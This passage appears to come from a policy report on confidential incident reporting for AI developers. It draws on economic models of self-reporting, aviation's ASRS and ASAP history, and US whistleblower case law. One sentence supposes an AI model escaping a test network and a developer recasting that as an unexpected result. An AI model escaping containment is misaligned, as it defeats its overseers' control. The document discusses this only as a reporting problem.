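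The employer could instead count only the events it discovers without a report. A person who reports then loses s, a person who stays silent still has an expected loss of p(F + qD), and the limit on s at p = 0.05 rises from −4.5 to 5.5. The threat of a strike now encourages reporting. The five-year condition in the FAA's waiver works in a similar way. But a repeat offender can keep a clean record by reporting every repetition, and if reported acts also go unpunished, the scheme does nothing to deter further repetition.

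Stafford models a scheme in which firms can repair a bad record by reporting violations. She bases it on the policy of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which reduces penalties for firms that disclose violations. In her worked example, regulators have a 5 per cent chance of inspecting a trusted firm in each period and a 25 per cent chance of inspecting a targeted one. Firms can report accidental spills but get no credit for reporting deliberate pollution. A targeted firm that reports a spill has an 80 per cent chance of regaining trusted status, provided inspectors do not catch it polluting deliberately in the same period. Under this scheme, some firms that used to control their pollution to stay trusted stop doing so, because they can regain that status cheaply by reporting. Others that had neither looked for spills nor controlled their pollution start doing both. Each effect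 occurs only within a narrow range of costs, and Stafford has no data on how many real firms fall within that range.

Her result is a reason for AI developers to keep reported slips off the disciplinary record without letting those reports erase existing entries. If reports could erase entries, an engineer who had deliberately disabled a safeguard could restore their reputation by reporting a few harmless typing errors.

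### Softer ways of counting

If a reported event adds only a share w of D to the later sanction, the limit becomes pF + (p − w)qD. At p = 0.05, a report with c = 0 is then still worth making if w is at most 0.55. Counting a reported event as half a strike (w = 0.5) would just meet this condition. A time limit on the record instead reduces q, because there is less time for the later sanction to occur while the record still counts. The employer can also drop the extra penalty and require the reporter to help correct the cause. The figures below assume that c is zero, that the time limit halves q, and that the corrective work reduces the person's payoff by 4 whether they report the event or the employer discovers it.

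| Treatment of repeated events | Highest acceptable s at p = 0.2 | Highest acceptable s at p = 0.05 | What a repeat offender can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra penalty | 20 | 5 | Repeat the act at the same price |
| Every recorded event counts | 12 | −4.5 | Stay silent |
| Only events found without a report count | 22 | 5.5 | Report each repetition and keep a clean record |
| Reported events count half | 17 | 0.5 | Report each repetition for half the later penalty |
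| Every event counts, with a time limit | 16 | 0.25 | Wait until the record expires |
| Corrective work replaces the extra penalty | 16.8 | 1.2 | Do the work badly |

Half-strikes and time limits barely keep reporting worthwhile at p = 0.05, and a c of 1 would be enough to stop people reporting under either. Corrective work does only slightly better on these numbers, but it also makes the next event less likely, and the employer can check whether the person did it without needing another confession. Where the cause is a confusing settings page, the employer can pay for the redesign itself, which brings the limit back up to 5. It can then reserve heavier sanctions for people who ignore a correction they agreed to make.

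Achim and Knoepfle (2024), in *Relational enforcement*, reach a compatible result for breaches that last. In their model, the enforcer does best by stopping inspections while a person admits to being out of compliance and collecting fines during that period. The total fine then depends on how long the breach lasts, whereas a strike system counts how often someone reports one. An engineer who reports an open network connection and closes it within the hour would pay very little.

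The EPA policy that Stafford describes combines several of these devices. A firm must disclose a violation within 21 days of discovering it, normally correct it within 60, and take steps to prevent a recurrence. It loses the full waiver if the same or a closely related violation occurred at that facility in the past three years, or at the parent company's other facilities in the past five. It must also hand over whatever it saved by breaking the rule. This removes any profit from violating on purpose and then reporting, but it leaves deliberate violators no reason to come forward. A rational firm breaks the rule only if its gain exceeds pF, so handing over the gain would cost it more than keeping quiet. The policy should therefore attract mostly reports of accidents and oversights, unless firms learn after the act that detection is likelier than they thought.

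The harshest way to treat repeat offenders is to deny them leniency altogether. For a lone engineer, this raises s to 100 while the expected penalty for silence at p = 0.05 is still 5, so the engineer won't report a second time. Chen and Rey (2012), in *On the Design of Leniency Programs*, find a related problem in price-fixing cartels, which amnesty normally weakens because each member fears that another will confess. If an industry can use the amnesty only once, its members can report together, receive the reduced penalty and form a new cartel. No member can gain by reporting the second cartel, so it is as stable as if the amnesty had never existed.

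Chen and Rey's result changes if the authority watches the industry closely after the first report. A ban on repeat leniency then makes the programme less effective but not useless, and the best policy is to offer more leniency than before. A developer could similarly increase its checks on an engineer's next few tests. If that raised p to 0.5, the limit would be 45 even if every event counted. But the engineer may resent the extra attention and would include it in c when deciding whether to make the first report. Automatic checks on everyone's settings would avoid singling out the engineer who reported honestly.

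It is uncertain how much real cartels exploit leniency in this way. FREE Policy Brief's *The Issue of Repeat Cartel Offences* says it is unclear whether leniency has prevented repeat offences or whether firms have learned to collude under it.

### Where the assumptions fail

People often learn more about p after the event. Feess and Walzl, in *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting*, model offenders who discover how likely they are to be caught before they decide whether to confess. Suppose p will turn out to be either 0.05 or 0.35, with equal odds. The average is 0.2, so the employer sets s at 20. An engineer who finds that the logs captured everything reports and receives a sanction of 20, while one who finds that they captured nothing keeps quiet and faces an expected sanction of 5. Before the act, the expected sanction is therefore 12.5 instead of 20, so the choice of whether to report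 removes more than a third of the deterrence. The employer could get both to report by cutting s to 5, but the expected sanction would then also fall to 5. A short reporting deadline helps because it gives people less time to find out how likely they are to be caught.

Staff may also misjudge p, or not realise they did anything wrong. Kaplow and Shavell recommend the largest feasible F for people who do not report, since a higher F lets the enforcer examine fewer people for the same deterrent effect. In a workplace, an engineer who never noticed the wrong setting would then face the same punishment as one who hid it. The employer should use the heavier sanction only when it can show that the person knew about the event, even though this weakens the threat.

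The enforcer also has to keep checking after reports start arriving. If managers cut audits because they think the reports make them unnecessary, p falls and silence becomes attractive again. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) similarly concludes that severe penalties deter people only if the enforcer is committed to gathering information. Kaplow and Shavell also find that the best scheme always includes some checking.

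Examiners also make mistakes. If they miss 10 per cent of the guilty people they examine, the limit at p = 0.2 falls from 20 to 18. False accusations matter more for fairness. Kaplow and Shavell point out that if every guilty person confesses, anyone the enforcer later punishes for failing to report is innocent. No real scheme works that well, but the better a scheme works, the more carefully an employer should examine the evidence against someone who denies wrongdoing.

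Conscience makes people more likely to report. If telling the truth is worth m to a person, the basic condition for reporting becomes s + c ≤ pF + m. At p = 0.05, with every event counting and s and c at zero, anyone whose m is at least 4.5 still reports. Most honest reporting in safety work probably depends partly on m, which is one reason to doubt that staff would stop reporting as abruptly as the formulas imply. An employer that punishes candour may reduce m over time, but the model treats m as fixed.

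The simple models also assume that reports are true. In Stafford's model, a firm with a bad record might invent a spill to regain its good standing, so she assumes the penalty for fraud is high enough to prevent this. Among engineers, a subtler lie is more likely. If slips carry no sanction and deliberate skips carry a sanction of 20, the engineer in C has an incentive to describe the skip as a slip. Kaplow and Shavell's extended model, which covers several kinds of act, can be used to calculate how much checking would remove that incentive. With a sanction of 100 for lying, the employer has to verify at least one in five reports of innocent slips. If a lesser admission carries a sanction of 10, the employer has to verify about one in nine reports of that kind. The employer doesn't need to check further when an engineer admits to the skip, because the scheme includes nothing worse to hide.

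This is awkward for just culture, because the people who claim to have made an honest error face the closest scrutiny. But an employer can check a report against the test logs without treating its author as a suspect. If it never checks, its sanction for deliberate conduct will fall mainly on people who admit they acted deliberately.

### Rewards for reporting someone else

In variants D and E, a colleague reports the engineer who skipped the check and hid it. In D, the colleague is a bystander who faces no sanction, so the only obstacle to reporting is c, which may now include retaliation. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), which looks for ways to stop AI agents colluding, describes two tools that authorities use on humans. Leniency gives immunity or a lower fine to the first cartel member who confesses with evidence. Whistleblowing schemes give insiders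 a protected channel and sometimes money. A reward of W is enough to get the bystander to report if W is at least c.

The colleague in E took part and may need both tools. This person reports if s + c − W ≤ pF. Suppose pF is 5 and c is 30, because the rest of the team will shun whoever speaks up. Even with a full pardon, reporting leaves the colleague 25 worse off than staying silent. A reward of 25 closes that gap and still leaves the colleague 5 worse off for having taken part, so it preserves deterrence. However, another participant who is about to leave the company and cares little what the team thinks could join in the shortcut, report it and come out almost 25 ahead. Employers cannot observe c, so a reward large enough for the most exposed witness will overpay others. If confidentiality can reduce the colleague's c from 30 to 5, it closes the same gap without giving anybody a reason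 to take part. For participants, an employer should therefore try confidentiality before offering money.

Some economists still favour large rewards. Chen and Rey report that Giancarlo Spagnolo would pay the first informant all the fines levied on the other cartel members. They also cite Aubert, Rey and Kovacic, who argue that rewarding individuals deters collusion more effectively than reducing fines, but warn that it could harm firms' incentives to innovate and cooperate. That risk would matter to an AI developer, because its engineers rely on one another to find faults.

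Chen and Rey themselves worry that participants will treat the reward as shared income. Suppose two engineers skip a check together, the fine F is 100, and the probability of detection p is 0.2. The employer pays 80 to whichever engineer reports first, and the other pays the fine. If they agree to report every time and each is equally likely to be first, each loses 10 on average, compared with 20 if both stay silent. In this example, any reward above 60 makes the plan cheaper than silence. Laboratory subjects have adopted similar strategies when the amnesty was generous enough.

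Leniency without a reward works much better in this example. If the first engineer to report pays nothing and the other pays 100, each has reason to report first. When both race to report, each expects to lose 50, compared with 20 if both could rely on the other's silence. If the employer pardoned both, each would lose nothing. Leniency can therefore strengthen deterrence when participants compete to report, which it cannot do for a lone self-reporter. Landeo and Spier (2018), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency*, study a version in which the discount depends on the order of reporting, and find that the race produces faster detection and stronger deterrence.

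One witness's silence can also keep another from speaking. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2020) models an accused person who has power over the witnesses and retaliates as hard as possible against any message that makes a conviction more likely. When two witnesses decide in turn whether to speak and the first stays silent, the second does too, whatever they saw. An employer might weaken this effect by taking statements separately, so that no witness knows who has already spoken.

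The company's liability complicates E further. Angelucci and Han observe that leniency schemes for companies often also protect the employees involved, whereas schemes for employees are rare and have no systematic way of dealing with the sanction against the company. A developer that faces the full penalty after an engineer's report has a motive to discourage such reports, regardless of its policy.

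Leniency for only the first person to report suits deliberate, concealed conduct, where the participants would otherwise protect each other. It would do harm after an honest mistake by a whole team, because the employer needs every account of what happened and has no reason to punish people who were slower to give theirs. Even in E, the engineer who reports second may know things the first does not, so reducing the sanction for a full second account is probably worth some loss of deterrence.

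## What decades of confidential reporting in aviation and other industries show

The incentive models predict that a self-interested person will report an unsafe act only if reporting leaves them no worse off than staying silent. American aviation has provided a test of this prediction since the 1970s, because its regulator first offered people a very broad pardon and later withdrew part of it. That history is fairly good evidence about what makes people report, but weaker evidence about whether their reports prevent accidents.

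### How NASA handles a report

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes an ordinary report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). A controller had told him to remain clear of a block of controlled airspace. Another radio call drowned out part of the message, so he thought he was cleared to enter and flew through a corner of the airspace. This caused no harm, but he had broken a rule, and another pilot could easily mishear the same words.

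According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's circular, such a report goes through five steps.

1. Two analysts screen it within five working days.
2. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the responsible authorities with the reporter's name still attached.
3. If it describes a hazard that others need to know about, NASA sends an alert without names to whoever can correct it.
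4. Analysts combine all the reports about one event into a single record and pick out those that deserve detailed study. They may telephone the reporter with questions.
5. NASA returns the strip bearing the reporter's name, deletes anything else that could identify the people involved, adds the reports it has studied to a public database and destroys the originals.

According to Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980), about 16 per cent of reports in 1979 needed a telephone call, and analysts reached roughly 70 per cent of those reporters. NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality, according to the FAA's circular. The FAA funds the system, but NASA bars its analysts from holding continuing jobs with the FAA or the airlines.

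NASA cannot order repairs, but it can send alerts. In 2023 it sent one about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, and the airport replied that it would enlarge and move a painted X that marked pavement closed to aircraft. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) counts more than 8,150 alerts from over 2.3 million reports, or about one for every 280. Reports that lead to no alert are still useful in the database and in a monthly bulletin that reprints extracts for other pilots to learn from. Accascina points out that anyone can read both, including pilots who don't work for an airline.

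### What the five-year condition counts

The American ban on using ASRS reports in enforcement is a federal regulation, but the sanction waiver is agency policy, set out in a circular that is not legally binding by its own terms. The FAA could therefore withdraw the waiver more easily than the ban, and it tried to withdraw the waiver in 1979.

The waiver excludes crimes, accidents and incompetence. It applies only if the violation was inadvertent and the person reported it within ten days and had no finding of violation in the previous five years. The circular does not define "inadvertent", and AOPA's *NASA’s potentially complicating caveat* draws pilots' attention to that condition in particular.

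The five-year condition depends on findings of violation, not on how many reports a pilot files. A pilot who reports five altitude errors in five years remains eligible for the waiver if the FAA hears of none of them. Suppose another pilot reports a single error, but a controller reports it too and the FAA makes a finding of violation. That pilot avoids the penalty, but the finding goes on record and rules out another waiver for five years. The FAA still may not use the pilot's later reports as evidence.

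Many pilots have misunderstood this condition. AIN's *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system* (2007) describes a widespread belief, which NASA had to correct, that a person may file only one report every five years. AVweb's *ASRS* explains that pilots who believe this keep quiet about small incidents and save their one report for "the big one". The incentive models predict this behaviour when every report counts as a strike, although no such rule exists. An AI developer that copied the American condition would need to explain on the reporting form itself that filing a report does not use up any allowance.

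Counting only findings also leaves a gap, because NASA cannot identify repeat reporters after it returns the name strips. The gap is tolerable in aviation partly because controllers and radar detect some violations without any report, and partly because airlines run their own schemes, whose reviewers know who is reporting.

### What happened when the FAA narrowed the waiver

The FAA's first reporting programme, in 1975, failed only partly because of the threat of penalties. Eisenbraun traces pilots' distrust to an earlier study of near collisions, in which participants believed the FAA had manipulated or omitted their data. When NASA took over in 1976, the FAA also got pilots' and controllers' organisations to agree to recommend the programme to their members. Because these changes happened at about the same time, the later rise in reports cannot show how much was due to NASA receiving the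 reports and how much to the terms offered to reporters.

If anyone reported an incident within five days, the FAA waived discipline for everyone involved. The waiver did not cover crimes, accidents, or cases of recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct that the FAA could prove from other evidence. Someone who had hidden a mistake was also protected from discipline if a colleague reported it in time. The program's designers had expected about 2,000 reports a year and received more than 5,000.

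In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed to abolish the waiver and keep only the anonymity. He said that in 1976 and 1977 the agency had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, but that the waiver had prevented it from pursuing another 116, about a quarter of the combined total. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond added that his regional directors had unanimously found nothing useful in the reports that the FAA did not already know.

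His critics disputed most of this. John Burton, who chaired the congressional subcommittee overseeing the FAA, replied that about 28 per cent of the lost cases had failed because the agency had not asked NASA within 45 days whether a report existed, as the rules required. In another 40 per cent, he found defects in the FAA's equipment or procedures. That leaves fewer than 40 cases over two years. ASRS managers also examined some 3,300 FAA queries from 1978 and found that only 175 matched a report. In 21 of those, the alleged conduct was deliberate or otherwise outside the waiver, so FAA staff seem to have dropped cases they were free to pursue. The reports had also been useful, since alerts in 1979 prompted one major airport to resurface a slippery runway and led to corrections of outdated charts.

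The two sides compromised. From 1979 the waiver covered only people who had filed a report themselves and could prove it. Any earlier finding of violation disqualified them, because the rule that counted only the past five years had not yet been added. The FAA could also continue its investigation and record a finding. In return, the FAA wrote the ban on using reports into its regulations.

Reporting grew over the long run under the narrower waiver, although pilots' and controllers' leaders had warned that people would stop reporting if Bond removed the waiver. NASA was receiving about 5,500 reports a year before the change. It had processed half a million by the reporting system's 25th anniversary in 2001, an average of some 20,000 a year, and it received 106,087 in 2023 alone. Air traffic grew over those decades and filing became easier, which may have hidden some loss of reports caused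 by the change. Even so, this experience makes it hard to maintain that reporters will come forward only if everyone else involved is pardoned too.

### Committees that know the reporter

In an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), an airline's staff send safety reports to their own company. These programmes usually rest on an agreement between the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA. A committee with a member from each reviews every report, decides whether the programme covers it, and agrees on a response, such as extra training. Because the committee can know who filed each report, it can notice a third from the same pilot and discuss whether the pilot or the procedure is the cause. The pilot has a union representative in that discussion. The engineer in variant B, who reported three similar slips, would have no such help if a manager alone counted them.

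The programmes exclude five kinds of event, known as the "Big Five": crime, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol and intentional falsification. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the FAA may use the contents of a report as evidence if it involves one of the Big Five. If the committee excludes a report for another reason, the FAA will not use the contents, but it may open an independent investigation because of what it has learned. ASRS offers broader protection, since it also bans the use of information derived from the report. This difference could decide the outcome for the engineer in variant C, who deliberately skipped a check, because under an ASAP-style rule investigators could learn from an excluded report which test logs to read.

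NASA has pointed to other weaknesses in company schemes. Fear of liability can distort an investigation, reporters may hold back, and a company may be tempted to suppress findings that embarrass it or help its competitors. Lessons also stay inside a company that doesn't share them, as United's warning did before the crash of TWA Flight 514. Most airline programmes now also send their reports to ASRS, which deals with the last problem but not the others. These schemes are still spreading. FAA's *Expansion of Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP)* (January 2026) set out how a corporation could establish a programme covering several of its companies, and accepted such a programme as the confidential reporting system that FAA safety rules require.

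European law binds employers directly, without requiring them to sign an agreement. Regulation 376/2014 defines just culture as one that does not punish front-line staff for actions, omissions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. This standard resembles Reason's substitution test, since both depend on what one could fairly expect of that person. Employers must consult staff representatives and then adopt internal rules explaining how they will apply these principles. Each member state also names a body to which staff can complain if an employer breaks them.

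The regulation has no equivalent of the five-year condition. A third inadvertent violation gets the same protection as the first, and earlier events matter only if they help show that the latest one was not inadvertent. The engineer in variant B might fare better under this rule than under the American waiver, and the rule avoids the misunderstanding that AVweb describes. But when someone has already received several warnings, protection depends heavily on how employers and courts interpret the exception for serious disregard of an obvious risk.

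### Why a rising count is ambiguous

Organisations often cite the number of reports they receive as evidence that a scheme works. That number is the product of three others:

reports = events × share reported × reports per event.

Suppose an organisation receives 100 reports in one year and 200 the next. The increase could have come about in any of these ways.

| Second year | Events | Share reported | Reports per event | Reports |
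|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change from the first year | 1,000 | 10% | 1 | 100 |
| Staff trust the scheme more | 1,000 | 20% | 1 | 200 |
| More goes wrong | 2,000 | 10% | 1 | 200 |
| Colleagues report the same events | 1,000 | 10% | 2 | 200 |

Duplicate reports are common in aviation, partly because the rules encourage them. Pilots sometimes write to NASA "on behalf of myself and the first officer", but AIN notes that only the person named on the identification strip can receive the waiver, so each crew member has a reason to file separately. NASA welcomes the extra accounts because they give a fuller picture. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* records 2,079 reports on 1,458 events, so treating each report as a separate event would overstate the number of events by more than 40 per cent.

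A falling count is no easier to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) shows monthly reports dropping from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation suggests that winter weather may have raised the early figures, that members may have become safer, or that fewer people may have participated. In its annual overview, it treats the year's decline as encouraging but promises to check for "reporting fatigue". Reports to NASA fell by 39 per cent between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. Pilots have fewer errors to report when there are fewer flights, so that drop is very weak evidence about their trust in NASA.

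The mix of reporters can also be misleading. Air traffic controllers filed only 266 of the 8,846 reports NASA received in February 2026, while airline and air-taxi pilots filed more than half. Controllers have a separate FAA programme with its own terms, which probably explains some of the difference. NASA warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of the kinds of events they describe.

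The most useful check is an independent count of events. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Analysts can attempt such an estimate because bird strikes often leave physical traces even when nobody reports them. An AI developer could similarly count events in its logs. If the logs show 40 wrong network settings in each of two quarters, and staff report 10 of them in the first and 30 in the second, candour has improved and the number of errors has not changed. The logs would have to cover the same kinds of event throughout, and the comparison would still exclude near misses that leave no trace.

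An organisation can also compare minor events with serious ones that are hard to hide. If reports of minor events double while serious events stay level, more openness is a more likely explanation than more danger. Introducing a protection in some teams before others makes the comparison more reliable, because a change that affects everyone, such as a busier testing schedule, will show up in both groups.

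### Evidence from Denmark, railways, hospitals and data breaches

Advocates of non-punitive reporting often cite Denmark, which changed its aviation law in 2001 so that pilots and air traffic controllers could report in confidence and without punishment. Controllers filed far more reports afterwards. They are unlikely to have suddenly become worse at their jobs, so the reform almost certainly revealed events that would otherwise have gone unreported. But the reform also required controllers to report, so simply comparing the years before and after cannot show how much of the rise was due to protection and how much to compulsion. It also doesn't show whether collisions became less likely.

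A similar scheme has had less success on the American railways. The Federal Railroad Administration, their regulator, set up a close-call reporting system modelled on the ASRS, with NASA again receiving the reports. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of some 800 railway companies joined, and that some of those later left because they thought the scheme ineffective. The 23 may employ much more or much less than 3 per cent of the workforce, so the figure does not measure how many workers had protection. Still, the low membership shows that an independent and trusted receiver is not enough to make a scheme succeed. A pilot can report to NASA without the airline's support, but a railway worker can use the close-call system only if the employer has joined. An AI scheme that relied on companies to join voluntarily would have the same weakness, and the developers with most to hide would have the least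 reason to join.

The hospital research that Wei and Heim review mostly examines who reports incidents and why others stay silent. In one emergency department, healthcare providers identified most of the new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers found others. Other studies found that fear affects reporting even within internal hospital systems if the law requires the hospital to pass reports on with names attached. A company's promise of confidentiality therefore protects reporters only to the extent that whoever receives the report next must also keep it confidential. These findings do not show that patients came to less harm, which would require a measure of injuries that does not depend on staff reports.

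One study cited by Wei and Heim does use an outside measure. Kesari (2023) examined American state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. The laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1 per cent on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1 per cent fewer complaints about breaches. Since consumers made the complaints, a change in companies' willingness to report could not by itself produce the result. But the laws gave employees no protection, so the study supports mandatory reporting by organisations and did not test leniency for individuals.

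No comparable measure exists for ASRS. Safety officials credit it with contributing to several lasting changes, including the 1981 rule that bans non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical phases of flight. But NASA acknowledges in its anniversary bulletin that "incidents and accidents prevented are unknowable". Airlines also adopted better collision warnings, navigation and training over the same decades, and no country kept a matching group of airlines without confidential reporting for comparison.

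### What nine industries suggest for AI

Wei and Heim compared reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that regulators tend to run the mandatory schemes, which cover companies and severe harm, and may punish the conduct reported to them. Agencies without enforcement powers tend to run the voluntary schemes, which are meant for learning. Researchers agree that people who report their own near misses should not be punished. A regulator may prefer not to invite reports, because a long list of hazards could reflect badly on its oversight.

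They conclude that a country that wants both learning and accountability may need several schemes. The FAA alone has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. A single AI hotline that collected reports of engineers' mistakes and also opened investigations of their employers would combine two jobs that most of the nine industries keep separate.

Clear definitions also matter, particularly in mandatory schemes. When American rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. One later issued a voluntary recall for the same faults the regulator had identified. An AI developer could dispute what counts as a "safety incident" at least as easily, for example by describing a model's escape from a test network as an unexpected result of the experiment.

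Aviation's success depended on conditions that AI developers mostly lack. They compete fiercely and have almost no unions, among other differences. Pilots' and controllers' organisations vouched for ASRS from the start, whereas nobody has persuaded AI staff as a group to trust a particular receiver. In AI, no public body without enforcement powers receives reports as NASA does in aviation, and Accascina finds none in the SAFE proposal for sharing AI incidents. Wei and Heim add that AI causes harm across many industries, so a scheme has to involve far more parties than an aviation one. They also warn that copying the close cooperation between the FAA and airlines could give AI companies too much influence over their regulator.

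Removing names would also protect AI staff less well than it protects flight crews. Thousands of crews fly the same type of aircraft, and the FAA agreed to leave airlines' names and aircraft models out of the ASRS database when it was seeking support for the system. Only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, and perhaps a dozen people know about a given test, so a manager who reads an anonymised account of it will often know who wrote it. A useful report may have to describe the model's permissions, its stored memory and the tools it used. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) lists all three as possible contents of an incident report. Experts consulted for the paper warned that such reports could leak sensitive data and that attackers might target the reporting system.

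The largest difference is who imposes the penalty. The FAA can promise a pilot leniency because it can fine the pilot or suspend their licence. AI engineers need no licence, and the sanction they fear most is dismissal, which a public agency cannot waive without new legal powers. If a government copied ASRS exactly for AI, an engineer could send in a prompt and honest report, receive a stamped strip as proof, and still lose their job when the employer found the same event in its logs. The European regulation and the airline programmes come closer to what AI staff would need because they limit what an employer may do with a report, the regulation by law and the programmes by agreement.

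## How courts treat a reporter who has also broken a rule

If an engineer loses their job after reporting a wrong network setting, and their employer has no confidential reporting scheme, they would have to rely on the general law against retaliation. The closest decided cases come from American railways, where workers must tell their employer about injuries and sometimes reveal that they broke a rule when they do. The Federal Railroad Safety Act forbids railways from penalising workers for reporting a work injury in good faith, but most appeals courts that have considered the question let the railway punish the worker for breaking the rule.

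### What each side has to prove

The railway law borrows its rules of proof from an aviation statute of 2000. So does the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at publicly traded companies. As Judge Southwick explains in *Yowell v. Administrative Review Board* (2021), a worker has to prove four things:

1. The worker made a protected report.
2. The employer knew about it.
3. The employer took a harmful action, such as dismissal.
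4. The report was a contributing factor in that action.

The worker needs to show only that each of these is more likely than not. For the second, the Eighth Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, also accepts proof that the employer suspected the worker of making the report or should have known. A manager who guesses who wrote an anonymous report can therefore still be liable.

If the worker succeeds, the employer can use the same-action defence, which requires it to prove that it would have done the same without the report. It must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, so an employer loses the case if it shows only that it would probably have dismissed the worker anyway.

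In 2024 the Supreme Court settled a dispute about the fourth step. According to the syllabus of *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024) on Justia, Trevor Murray was a research strategist who told his supervisor that two leaders of the bank's trading desk were pressing him to slant his reports. UBS fired him shortly afterwards, and a jury found for him. An appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jury that Murray must prove "retaliatory intent", roughly hostility towards him for speaking up. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that a worker must prove that the report contributed to the dismissal, and that hostility is only one way to show this. To test the employer's defence, a court asks what the employer would have done to an otherwise identical employee who had made no report.

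The ruling left open how much a report must contribute. When the case returned to the Second Circuit, that court threw out the $903,300 award for a second time, with one judge dissenting (*Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC*, 2025). The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. The majority held that the report must have helped to cause the dismissal. If a company merely asks its lawyers about the risk of being sued before it fires a whistleblower, the report has affected the process without causing the firing. By Murray's own count in the petition to the Supreme Court, *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2025), eight circuits use the broader definition. SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025) records that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 24 November 2025, so the meaning of "contributing factor" still depends partly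 on where a worker sues.

### When the report exposes the misconduct

Michael Koziara was a track foreman at BNSF, a large freight railway. In September 2010 his crew used a front-end loader to prise up a timber plank at a level crossing, and the plank flew loose and broke his shinbone. He reported the injury. BNSF re-enacts every reported accident to learn how it happened. After the re-enactment, his supervisor concluded that he had carelessly walked into danger. A week later a crew member told the supervisor that Koziara had been taking used railway ties, the wooden beams under the rails. BNSF suspended him for 30 days for carelessness and dismissed him for theft.

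In *Koziara v. BNSF Railway Co*, BNSF dismissed Koziara for alleged theft after he reported an injury. The trial judge ruled that the report must have contributed to the dismissal because it started the events that led to it, and a jury then found for Koziara. Posner (2016), writing for the Seventh Circuit, rejected this reasoning. He wrote that the report caused the dismissal only in the sense that Koziara's birth did, and that the law requires a "proximate" cause, one close enough to matter legally. Koziara had also offered no evidence that BNSF disbelieved the theft allegation or had ever kept on a worker it caught stealing.

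The comparison with birth is weaker than it looks because people don't choose to be born. Workers do consider what an employer might find out when deciding whether to report an injury, and Congress passed the law to influence that decision. A better reason for the result is that the theft was unrelated to the injury and came to light through someone else's tip. If an injury report protected its author from every later discovery, a thief who had reported an injury would be better protected than one who hadn't.

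Jeff Yowell's case is harder because his report and his offence were almost the same act. His employer, a Texas railway, required workers to report injuries immediately, "no matter how small". In August 2017 he reported that he had hurt his knee during that night's shift. His account kept changing, and he eventually admitted that he had injured the knee the week before and not reported it. The railway dismissed him for failing to report promptly. Yowell argued that the railway could not explain the dismissal without mentioning his report.

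For several years the US Labor Department's Administrative Review Board, which hears appeals from workers in such cases, would have accepted that argument. In a 2012 case summarised in the U.S. Department of Labor's *USDOL/OALJ Reporter*, a railway had looked through a worker's discipline and injury record after he reported an injury. The board held that, as a matter of law, the report had contributed to his suspension. It abandoned this approach in 2019, reasoning that the approach focused on how the employer learned of wrongdoing instead of what the employer then did about it.

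The U.S. Department of Labor's *Brief for Respondent the Secretary of Labor* (2020) defended the new approach. It argued that Yowell's theory would let employees escape discipline by "essentially blowing the whistle" on themselves, and that the railway had a safety reason for its rule, since it could not inspect the scene of an accident it had not heard about. Southwick's court agreed that a protected report does not by itself shield a worker from the consequences of misconduct. He found support in four other circuits. Only the Ninth Circuit had disagreed, in a ruling that does not bind later courts. The Seventh and Eighth Circuits had relied partly on a requirement of intent or improper motive, which the Supreme Court's decision in Murray's case has since made harder to defend. Southwick's reasoning avoids that weakness because he expressly left intent aside.

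Much of the dispute depends on what courts assume would have happened without the report. If Yowell had said nothing, the railway might never have learned of the first injury and would then have had no reason to dismiss him. In its brief, the department instead assumes that the railway learns of his silence some other way. Under that test, the employer only has to show that it punishes the same offence just as severely however it finds out, not that it would have found out.

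This second test is a sensible way to detect a grudge, but it protects a self-reporter very little, because the employer can still lawfully impose the full sanction for what an honest report reveals. Courts can't easily read retaliation law as barring the use of the report as evidence, because the statute concerns why the employer acted, not how it learned of the violation.

Yowell's case also shows a difficulty with strict deadlines. Once he had missed his, staying silent was safer for him than reporting late. A railway needs prompt reports, but a late report is still more useful than none, and dismissing people for lateness makes those who miss the deadline less likely to report. An employer could keep the deadline and reserve its heaviest sanction for people who never report.

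Two rulings gave more weight to the danger to reporters. In the Ninth Circuit case, decided in 2020 and published by FindLaw, the judges found that a worker named Thorstenson could hardly have complied with his railway's reporting rule, so the railway had in effect punished him for reporting. The federal commission that hears mine safety disputes issued the other ruling in July 2026. A co-worker had struck Wanda Palo with a bag of heavy metal tools at the end of a shift. She told managers at once that she had been hit, and told her union the next morning that her hip hurt. U.S. Steel dismissed her for not reporting the injury "as soon as possible". *Wanda Palo v. United States Steel Corp* (Jordan and Baker, 2026) held that the discipline was inseparable from the report, since without the report there would have been nothing to punish.

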